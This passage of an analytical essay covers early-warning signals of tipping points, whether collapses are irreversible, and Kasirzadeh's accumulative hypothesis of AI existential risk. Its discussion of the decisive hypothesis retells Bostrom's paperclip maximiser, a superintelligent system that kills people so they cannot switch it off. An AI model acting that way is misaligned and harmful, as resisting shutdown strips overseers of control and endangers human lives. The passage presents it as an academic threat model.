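Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how it ended, and they rated that ending as much more likely than the others did. Dekker had warned accident investigators about hindsight for years before he wrote about drift.

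Hindsight weakens the claim that people should have foreseen a particular accident, but drift can still be visible at the time. Anyone at the airline could have compared 2,550 hours with the original 350, but they couldn't have told from the records whether the difference was dangerous.

### Matching the remedy to the explanation

People who misjudge a change because their baseline moves need to see every new figure beside a fixed baseline, such as an estimate of the fish stock before industrial fishing. Yes-or-no measures, such as whether a lake froze, can also help if there is a good reason for the dividing line. An arbitrary line on a temperature graph can suggest a threshold that doesn't exist.

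Someone in the self-torturer's position already has all the information, so more won't help him. He needs to choose a stopping point before the first offer and make it hard for himself to change his mind. If he is already partway up, he should compare the next setting with where he started. This works best if other people hold him to it, since the next step will always look worthwhile to him.

When many contributors share responsibility for a decline, stopping it requires either an authority that controls the total, such as a government setting a fishing quota, or an agreement that binds them all. Otherwise, each contributor could see the whole decline clearly, keep to a sensible personal limit and still change almost nothing. The authority must also know the total, which Canada's government did not in the case of the cod.

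Extra reporting may not help an organisation that drifts, since NASA drifted even though its engineers had documented the damage to the rings at length. People should have to justify current practice against the original standard instead of last year's, and convince a reviewer who is not responsible for the schedule and can stop the work. Rasmussen also recommended making the boundaries visible to the people who work near them and helping them learn to cope there, instead of only demanding that they follow written procedures. Because most relaxed standards do no harm, a strict reviewer will often block changes that would have been fine. This is easier to justify where an accident would be very hard to recover from.

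## Early-warning signals

A system can lose most of its resilience while its state hardly changes, so watching the state alone may give little warning. Some ecologists and physicists hope to detect the loss by measuring how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a threshold, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. If the method worked reliably, people could see the danger before a trigger arrived, even without knowing where the threshold lies.

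The household in debt clears a £600 repair bill in about three months when it has £200 to spare each month, but needs about eighteen months when it has £40. If a £600 repair comes up every year, the household with £40 to spare still owes about £220 from the first bill when the second arrives. Its debts grow larger, and one month in debt usually follows another. Someone who saw only the debts could notice both changes without knowing anything about the rent.

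### Why recovery slows

In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ − s, s is the pressure on the system. Close to the healthy state, a small deviation shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the value of the healthy state. This recovery rate is 2 when there is no pressure and falls to zero at x = 0.577, where the healthy state vanishes.

Real systems constantly receive small random disturbances. When a system recovers slowly, new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, and the fluctuations get bigger. Their *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. Successive readings also become more alike, meaning their *autocorrelation* rises, because the system recovers less between them.

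| Pressure (s) | Recovery rate | Time to undo nine tenths of a small disturbance | Variance, relative to no pressure | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 12 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Recovery takes about ten times as long in the last row as in the first. But most of this slowing happens very close to the threshold, and a system with sizeable random disturbances will rarely get that far. At a pressure of 0.2, the variance has risen by only half, yet with the noise assumed in the earlier example the system lasts only about 350 time units on average. The clearest warnings therefore come from systems that face only small disturbances.

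Measuring recovery time could also distinguish this equation from its smooth counterpart, dx/dt = −x − x³ − s, which has no threshold and recovers slightly faster as the pressure rises.

### Yeast, cyanobacteria and a lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on yeast growing in sugar solution. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so they partly feed on sugar their neighbours have digested. Cells at medium density grow about 40% faster than cells at low density, which gives the population a reinforcing feedback. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture, such as 1 part in 750, into fresh solution. This dilution put pressure on the population by acting like a death rate.

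At a dilution factor of 250, every culture survived. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures survived only if they started dense enough. Above that range, they all died. The team had therefore measured the threshold directly, which earlier experiments on warning signals had not done.

They then measured resilience by adding salt to some cultures for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct. To look for warnings without such a shock, the team followed at least 46 cultures at each dilution factor for five days. Close to the threshold, the standard deviation of the population density more than doubled, and fluctuations typically stayed correlated for more than a week, up from less than two days. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse. Skewness, a measure of lopsided fluctuations that other researchers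 had proposed as a warning, showed no trend.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the design was much more favourable than conditions outside a laboratory. The team compared dozens of copies of the same population at fixed pressures, whereas a fishery manager has one stock and a changing pressure. According to *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, another yeast study, the signal gets noisier near the threshold and the system must be observed for longer. Some of Dai's team later found that the signals grow less when neighbouring yeast populations exchange cells, possibly because migration evens out local fluctuations.

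In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) deliberately disturbed two cultures of cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, instead of relying on natural fluctuations. They also made the light brighter every day. Too much light harms these microbes, but in a dense culture the cells protect one another by casting shade. When some cells die, the survivors get more light and more of them die.

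Every four or five days, Veraart and colleagues flushed out 3 to 5% of the cells in two cultures and timed the regrowth. Recovery slowed steadily from early in the experiment until both cultures collapsed, although their density had stayed fairly high until then. Autocorrelation in the natural fluctuations also rose, but the variance showed no clear trend. Timing a system's recovery from a small disturbance therefore seems more reliable than waiting for its fluctuations to change. The researchers warned that even this method cannot predict the date of a collapse, because a random shock can tip the system before it reaches the threshold. They suggested using recovery rates to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

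In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the method on a whole lake. The lake had many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat them. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches during 2008 and 2009, and these bred. With fewer small fish, the larger kinds of zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) became more common, which changed the grazing on algae. For comparison, the researchers used a neighbouring lake that had the same weather but where bass already dominated.

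Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes during three summers. In 2009 and the first half of 2010, the variance of chlorophyll in the altered lake was at times much higher than in the comparison lake. The estimated recovery rate fell close to zero, and autocorrelation rose close to one. The two lakes' food webs became similar in August 2010, more than a year after the first warnings.

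That is a year before the shift was complete. The shift had already begun, since the small fish were declining when the signals appeared, and the researchers did not test whether it could still be reversed. They said detection was possible because the pressure was slow, measurements were frequent and used identical methods, and there was a comparison lake. They had chosen these conditions to give the signals the best chance of showing up. Carpenter acknowledged in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

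### Eight centuries of felled trees

Few human societies have left records good enough for this kind of analysis, but the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest did, because archaeologists can use tree rings to date the timbers in their buildings to the year. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used the number of trees felled each year between about 500 and 1300 CE as a measure of building activity.

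Building boomed and slumped several times, and the slumps mostly coincided with people leaving villages and changing their pottery and architecture. The researchers suggest that discontent built up slowly while conformity kept people in the old way of life, until a change of attitude spread quickly. They could not measure attitudes, so they assumed that tension and insecurity would affect how steadily people cut trees.

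For each boom, the team removed the long-term trend and calculated the autocorrelation from one year to the next in a moving window, usually 60 years long. This autocorrelation rose before four of the five slumps. They compared each series with 1,000 randomised versions and estimated the probability of such a set of rises occurring by chance at 0.0038. Climate alone did not explain the pattern, since poor years for growing maize occurred throughout the booms without ending them.

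The exception was the most dramatic case, in the late 1200s, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners area, where Utah, Colorado, New Mexico and Arizona now meet. The signals beforehand were erratic. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to external causes, including a sharp worsening of the climate and pressure from other groups. The record for that period is also short, so noise may have hidden the signal.

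The study gives modest support to the claim that societies lose resilience before they change abruptly. Tree felling is a very indirect measure of discontent. The rising variance in the record is weaker evidence than the autocorrelation, because the team looked at periods when building was growing, and larger counts usually vary more.

### Missed collapses and false alarms

These signals can only warn of a gradual loss of resilience. A large enough shock can make a healthy system collapse even if it has shown no slowing. Chance can also tip a system whose resilience has not changed. Such a collapse happens quickly, and according to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), any warning must be equally brief.

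Early-warning signals can also miss tipping caused by fast change. In the equation for rate-induced tipping, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with μ = 1, the recovery rate is exactly 2 at every fixed value of λ. Records from a period when λ was constant would therefore show no loss of resilience, yet a sudden rise in λ at any rate above 1 could still tip the system. If the rise speeds up gradually, there is some warning because the recovery rate falls, reaching about 0.63 when λ rises steadily at a rate of 0.9.

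Early-warning signals can also appear when no abrupt collapse is coming. Suppose a population follows dx/dt = (1 − s)x − x². As s rises towards 1, the population shrinks smoothly to zero, without a jump or hysteresis, and its recovery rate, 1 − s, also falls to zero. An earlier laboratory study reported warning signals in water fleas, but Dai and colleagues suspected that it involved a gradual transition of this kind. Slower recovery therefore does not prove that a system has the threshold the boiling-frog model needs.

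Researchers can also find misleading warning signals if they look only at systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this mistake to one made in a Californian criminal trial. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. But several people in a city of millions may match, so a match alone does not make guilt nearly certain. California's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

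Boettiger and Hastings simulated many populations under constant conditions. Nothing was pushing them towards a threshold, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Just before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation. A population that collapses by chance has to take a run of steps in the same direction, and that run looks like slow recovery. Records of famous collapses would therefore show warning signals in some cases even if no resilience had been lost.

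The Pueblo study is open to this objection, since the researchers picked each slump by eye and then looked at the years before it. The randomised series show that the trends are unlikely to be noise, but not how often similar trends occurred without a slump. The yeast results avoid the problem because the team set the pressure and followed many replicate populations.

Even a fairly good test would raise many false alarms, because most systems are not near collapse at any one time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 monitored fisheries are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 80% of those but also raises an alarm for 10% of the rest. It will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. Acting on every alarm could still make sense if a collapse would do far more harm than a temporary cut in fishing.

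### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The circulation reinforces itself by carrying salt north, which makes the water there denser and more likely to sink. Fresh water from rain and melting ice weakens the circulation. In some climate models, this feedback creates a threshold with hysteresis.

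In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used early-warning statistics to forecast when the circulation would cross the threshold for collapse. They estimated a date around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. The interval in the first published version was 2025 to 2095.

Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, too short a period for this method. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, and subtracted twice the global average to allow for global warming. Both the variance and the autocorrelation had risen. To estimate when the circulation would collapse, they assumed that it behaves like the standard equation for a threshold with a fold and that the pressure on it is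 approaching its critical value at a steady pace.

By their own calculations, the useful period is narrow. Using 50 years of data at a time, they can reliably detect a rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years or so, a random fluctuation is likely to tip the system before it reaches the threshold. These figures hold only if the estimated pace of approach to the threshold is right. The early temperatures also come from a limited number of ships, and changes in measurement methods can alter a record's variance without any change in the ocean.

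Other work raises similar doubts about the statistics. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a complex climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that, in another simulated collapse, the usual statistical signals depended on the period analysed. It proposed instead tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. On that measure, it concluded that the real circulation is heading towards tipping, though this does not confirm the 2023 date.

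The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025), which examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels or very large additions of fresh water to the North Atlantic. The circulation did not collapse completely in any of them. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up to the surface, and water had to sink somewhere to balance it. A new overturning circulation formed in the Pacific in almost all the models, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic one. The simple threshold equation leaves out this balancing feedback.

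Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse, since a circulation that survives in a much weaker form could still do great harm to the climate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also point out that climate models may make the circulation look more stable than it is. Agreement among 34 models is therefore less reassuring than 34 independent tests would be.

The dispute continued in 2026. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, simulated the ocean in fine detail and slowly added fresh water. The Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the real Gulf Stream since 1993, but it is gradual, unlike the simulated jump. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June, describes a divided field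 in which warning indicators suggest that the circulation is losing stability, but researchers have also identified new mechanisms that should stabilise it.

This evidence suggests that a weakening is likely, a complete collapse this century is uncertain, and the date forecast in 2023 deserves little confidence. Physical measures such as freshwater transport look more promising than general statistics because scientists can connect them to a particular feedback.

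### What a society adopting AI would need

To use these signals for a society that is adopting AI, researchers would first have to choose what to measure, such as how well hospitals keep working or how much people trust public institutions. They would then need many readings, taken the same way, over a period much longer than the society takes to recover from an ordinary disruption. The pressure would have to change slowly enough for researchers to see recovery at each stage. A comparable society without AI would help rule out other causes, as the second lake did for Carpenter's team.

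Nobody has a long enough record to detect these signals in societies adopting AI. ChatGPT brought conversational AI to the general public in November 2022, so a monthly record starting then would have fewer than 50 readings. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had about 1,800 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and still could not settle whether it is nearing collapse. If a society takes a year to recover from a disruption, four years would include only about four recoveries, too few to show whether they are slowing. AI systems also change within months, and so many countries are adopting them at once that hardly any are left for comparison. A pandemic or a recession during the same years could produce the same signals.

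Comparing many organisations is more practical than watching one society. An outage of an AI service is a small disturbance, and researchers could time how long companies or hospitals take to recover from one. If those that rely more on AI recover more slowly, or recover more slowly each year, that would be a sign of lost resilience. Drills could provide the same information without an outage. Organisations would need to start logging these recoveries now, while some still rely on AI very little. The results would identify fragile organisations but could miss a weakness that exists only in the links between them.

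## When a collapse becomes irreversible

Italy had its electricity back within a day of the 2003 blackout. Lake Veluwe stayed murky for about twenty years, and the Newfoundland cod fishery stayed closed for 32. All three recovered at least partly, because what they needed to recover still existed. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, but the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914, and after that no ban on hunting could bring the species back.

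The boiling-frog model's sixth claim, that a collapse is hard to reverse, is loose enough to cover both the cod and the pigeon. Hysteresis makes a collapse slow and expensive to undo, but not necessarily permanent. Even a permanent collapse need not be an existential catastrophe, since humanity survived the pigeon's extinction.

### What counts as existential

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Ord also includes a collapse that leaves "some remote chance of recovery", and deliberately keeps the cut-off vague. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis proposes a clearer wording, the destruction of "the vast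 majority" of that potential. Under either definition, permanently losing a small part of humanity's potential does not qualify.

Ord dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return, even if the worst damage comes later. If climate change this century made a disaster in a later century all but certain, the existential catastrophe would happen this century, and people could live through it without noticing.

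Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks how anyone could tell that a collapse is irreversible. In one of her examples, a war or pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, the survivors can never be sure that one has happened, because civilisation might still recover. Greaves prefers, with some hesitation, to define it by a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a collapse cuts humanity's chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 4%, and only a flourishing future has much value. The collapse has destroyed 95% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the survivors' descendants later flourish.

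Her definition suits gradual decline better, since people have to act before they know how it will end. Under this definition, whether a collapse counts as existential depends on the estimated chance of recovery, which the size of the collapse alone does not determine.

### From a hazard to a permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints. These distinctions apply to any hazard, not only AI.

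- *Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of this.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. Rebuilding would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technology.
- *Permanent human disempowerment* means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, so this endpoint does not require a collapse.

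In one account, an existential outcome that follows from a catastrophe develops in stages. A hazardous process has serious effects, these spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and people fail to preserve or recover what they need, which leads to the existential outcome. Some stages may overlap or not occur.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that every arrow in this chain needs its own evidence. The chain has six arrows, so if each stage had an even chance of leading to the next, one hazard in 64 would reach the end. The evidence also tends to be much better for the early arrows than for the last ones. The Italian blackout, for example, is evidence that a small fault can spread widely, but not that the damage would last. The model of two interdependent networks does not include repairs, so its collapse is permanent by assumption.

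A long delay does not prove permanence either. The cod fishery reopened in 2024 after 32 years of closure. An argument for permanence has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay blocked. One possible explanation is a loss of coordination, in which a society keeps its engineers, tools and books but cannot bring them together because communications are down or nobody has clear authority. That would slow recovery, but local groups may still cooperate, and larger institutions can grow from them.

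The total risk has two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

This is only bookkeeping, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in it, but it helps avoid the mistake of judging a precaution only by the chance of recovery. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and one catastrophe in ten would be permanent, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe is 1%. A precaution that mostly prevents the milder catastrophes might cut the chance of a catastrophe to 4% and the risk of a permanent one to 0.8%. One in five of the remaining catastrophes would then be permanent, so recovery from a catastrophe would be less likely even though everybody was safer.

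### Boring apocalypses

Research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards that could kill everybody fairly directly, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that this is too narrow. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, and exposure is the point at which the two meet. An earthquake is a risk to a town only if the town lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size. In the boiling-frog model, the hazard is the trigger and vulnerability is low resilience. The model leaves out exposure, which determines whether the trigger reaches the vulnerability.

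Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are inherent to living creatures, which need constant food, water and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, for example against asteroids. People create some through carelessness, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops, and keep others on purpose. A country that is ready to launch nuclear missiles on the warning of a fallible radar system accepts a higher risk of accidental war in exchange for a stronger deterrent.

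This way of thinking suggests more remedies. A country that grows a greater variety of crops is safer against blight, drought and blockade, even if it can't predict which one is coming. Liu and colleagues also worry that an easy technical fix for one hazard could give governments an excuse to ignore underlying weaknesses.

The formula organises the problem, but nobody has measured its terms for civilisation as a whole. The historical support is also narrower than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues call past collapses boring because many were slow and had several interacting causes, and they cite studies in which small shocks brought down vulnerable societies. This is evidence about how societies collapse, not whether they can recover. For example, a society that depends on one crop is very vulnerable to blight but can replant if somebody has stored other seed.

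### What happened after past collapses

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, according to Roman (2023) in *Theories and Models*. Complexity here includes specialised work, social ranks and central control. A society can lose much of this complexity while most of its members survive.

Archaeologists increasingly think that this is what usually happened. Science's *Collapse?* reports evidence that the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, the decline of the Classic Maya and the disappearance of ancient societies in the American Southwest were neither sudden nor disastrous for everybody. Villagers in north-east England kept Roman ways after the empire had gone. *Introducing Collapse* criticises the popular story that a handful of Maya started again among the ruins, and several million people speak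 Mayan languages today. The Pueblo farmers who left the Four Corners in the late 1200s have descendants in New Mexico and Arizona.

Some people may even have gained from collapse. Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that collapse has often been better for the general population than for the richest 1%. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, and that many had escaped taxation and domination. Skeletons can show how well the survivors ate, but they give less evidence of how many people died or were never born, so they don't capture the full harm.

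The historical record is good evidence that collapse does not usually destroy a population, its skills or its ability to organise, but weaker evidence about how quickly societies recover. When The New York Times (2024) asked the archaeologist Philip Riris, he would not draw practical advice from his findings on past populations. The reporter, Carl Zimmer, remarked that people facing a 500-year collapse would take little comfort from knowing that it could have lasted 1,000 years. By Ord's standard, though, a 500-year collapse followed by a full recovery is not an existential catastrophe.

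### Why a modern collapse might be different

Past collapses were regional. When one society failed, its people could move, and its neighbours still had seed, tools and knowledge. Kemp argues that a collapse today would be global, because all societies now belong to one economic system. This is probably the best reason to distrust the historical record as a guide, since no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

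The best reply is that a collapse would also break many of those connections. In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, whose research the Forethought Foundation funded, thought extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely after a disaster that killed half of humanity and left buildings and climate intact. She thought it still fairly unlikely after one that killed 99.99% and damaged both. The survivors would be scattered in groups that mostly failed or succeeded separately. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000.

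That result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, just as the chemical tank's safety depended on its four barriers failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a single disaster that kills every group, such as a long failure of harvests everywhere, the chance of extinction rises to just over 1%, more than thirty times as high. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would raise the risk, but she thinks it is very hard to construct a scenario in which a disaster is equally severe everywhere, and a nuclear winter might end farming in the northern hemisphere but not in all of the southern.

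Another argument that a collapse would be irreversible is that most people no longer know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked survival skills that the local Inuit had built up over many generations. She answers that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if half of humanity died and only a tenth of the surviving farmers could carry on, more than 50 million people could grow their own food. Other survivors would have time to learn, because leftover food and goods would last some of them between a year and a decade.

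This answers the question of survival well, but knowing how to grow millet does not help anyone make steel or antibiotics. Rodriguez spent only five to ten hours on the part about survival without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She calls the work a first step.

The main argument that industry might never return is that earlier generations used up much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, and survivors without machines could not dig as deep. However, much of the metal is already refined and above ground, in buildings, vehicles and scrapyards. Fuel would be harder to replace. Charcoal can replace coal for some purposes, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with it, but forests grow back slowly and could support only a smaller industry. Rodriguez (2022) concluded in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse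 would cause technological stagnation?* that a second industrial revolution was achievable but might take much longer than the first. She has since marked that work as outdated.

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once. If it needed a rare combination of circumstances, a second might take a long time, which is another reason to doubt that survivors would recover quickly. That argument is less convincing because industry spread from Britain within decades, so no other society had time to invent it separately. Survivors would also know that engines and vaccines are possible, and would have broken examples and some books.

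A commenter on the forum post *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* believes that most existential risk researchers put the chance of recovery above 90% as long as something like the scientific method survives. This is one person's impression, not a survey, and the scientific method might not survive centuries of poverty.

On balance, the replies suggest that collapse alone is unlikely to cause extinction and that eventual recovery is more likely than not. They offer much less reassurance about how long recovery would take. During that time, a poor and scattered population would be more vulnerable to a drought or volcanic winter, and Rodriguez's extinction estimates don't include a second catastrophe.

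### What a threshold cannot establish

In the equation behind the theory of thresholds, dx/dt = x − x³ − s, no collapse is permanent. At a pressure of 0.2, with the noise assumed earlier, Kramers's formula gives an average wait of about 110 billion time units before random disturbances lift the system out of the collapsed state, so the collapse is permanent in practice unless someone intervenes. If the pressure drops to zero, the wait falls to about 1.2 million time units, and deliberately raising x by slightly more than 1 is enough for the system to return to the healthy state by itself.

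In the equation, the healthy state is always available at low enough pressure, because changes in x don't change the equation. Real losses can change the dynamics that the equation describes. When the last pigeon dies, the flock has no healthy state to return to, and the same might be true of a civilisation if all its technical knowledge disappeared or the climate could no longer support farming. A regime strong enough to block every attempt at recovery would also make a loss last. Each of these mechanisms needs its own evidence, separate from evidence of a threshold.

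Someone who shows that a society is close to a threshold has given a good reason to expect a sudden collapse, but must still explain why the survivors could never rebuild. This objection applies to any theory in which gradual damage ends in an existential catastrophe, including Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and she replies to it.

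## The accumulative hypothesis about AI

Kasirzadeh applied the boiling-frog model to AI in a paper posted in 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any system taking over the world, because the kinds of harm AI ethics researchers already study could add up and leave society too weak to survive a shock.

### The two hypotheses

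Kasirzadeh calls the usual view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis. It holds that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips, so it kills them.

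On the accumulative hypothesis, AI instead causes many less severe disruptions over a long period. Together they erode resilience until "some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". This does not require superintelligence. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but can together change the climate irreversibly. She lists six kinds of social risk that could build up this way: unaccountable and opaque AI, unfair automated decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability.

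Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive and accumulative risks is somewhat sharper than the one in earlier literature. As *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, Bostrom described a slow existential catastrophe in 2002, in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. But Ord also dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return, so his decisive moment can fall in the middle of a long decline. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of researchers don't assume a sudden event. Her main addition is therefore the claim that familiar social harms could cause a slow catastrophe.

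### How small disruptions would build up

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a set of connected subsystems and focuses on three. In the economy, investors and companies decide which AI gets built, and AI in turn changes how markets work. In politics, governments fund and regulate AI, while AI gives them and their opponents new ways to watch and persuade people. In the military, the hope of an advantage attracts money to AI, and AI then becomes part of how countries defend themselves.

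The path to catastrophe has four stages. First, various AI systems cause local disruptions, which may be minor. These disruptions then spread between linked subsystems. Next, they interact and make one another worse. Finally, society loses its ability to correct itself, so new disruptions add to the instability instead of fading, and the system collapses.

She contrasts the two paths in three respects.

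| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disruption | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Quickly, to every critical subsystem | Selectively, through particular groups of subsystems |
| How it becomes a catastrophe | The superintelligence's gains reinforce one another and nothing checks them | Disruptions interact and gradually wear down resilience |

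One of her diagrams plots the risk's severity against time. The decisive path rises sharply, the accumulative path climbs slowly, and both cross a line marking existential catastrophe. The slow climb fits her own definition poorly, because a steady increase in severity is visible to everyone, whereas a system that is losing resilience may look almost healthy until the trigger arrives.

### The perfect storm of 2040

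Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

An earlier version, set in 2035, describes manipulation and insecurity. People can hardly tell deepfakes (realistic AI-generated recordings) from real recordings, and propagandists tailor the fakes to each viewer. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and link hijacked devices into networks that attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

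By 2040 many democracies have also adopted mass surveillance. People censor themselves, and trust in the media and public institutions has fallen. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and political obstacles and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented a meaningful universal basic income. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, with separate technologies and rival digital currencies. Trading algorithms react to one another so quickly that they magnify market swings.

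Kasirzadeh supports parts of this account with recent events, such as Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against activists. Her evidence that surveillance makes people censor themselves comes from qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can show how the effect works there but not how common it is elsewhere.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose power. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems worsen in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which the combatants may use AI without legal restraint. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely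 difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility.

### The argument as six premises

Kasirzadeh does not set out her argument as numbered premises, but it needs roughly these six.

1. AI will cause many disruptions of limited severity in different parts of society.
2. Society will not repair most of them before more arrive.
3. The disruptions will interact, so that together they erode resilience more than they would separately.
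4. There is a threshold, so that a weakened society can collapse instead of just getting worse.
5. A trigger will come while society is weak.
6. The collapse will be unrecoverable.

She claims only that this could happen, and that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive path. So the premises only need to be plausible together, but a possibility that depends on all six could still be remote.

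In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) similarly argues that AI will cause several harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He considers his paper and Kasirzadeh's complementary, since he looks for general mechanisms while she uses abstract systems analysis and an admittedly speculative story.

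The claim that AI will cause many disruptions is the safest of the six premises. Bales lists harms including cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. The evidence for them varies. For example, he thought it plausible in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had had little impact on election results. But the premise can be true even if several of these harms never happen.

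It is much less clear that society will fail to repair the damage. In Kasirzadeh's account the feedbacks mostly reinforce one another, and Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this choice. Bales grants that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which might reduce other harms too. He leaves such effects out because he wants to explore how things could go badly. That is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but we can't use the scenario to estimate how likely society is to fail to repair the damage.

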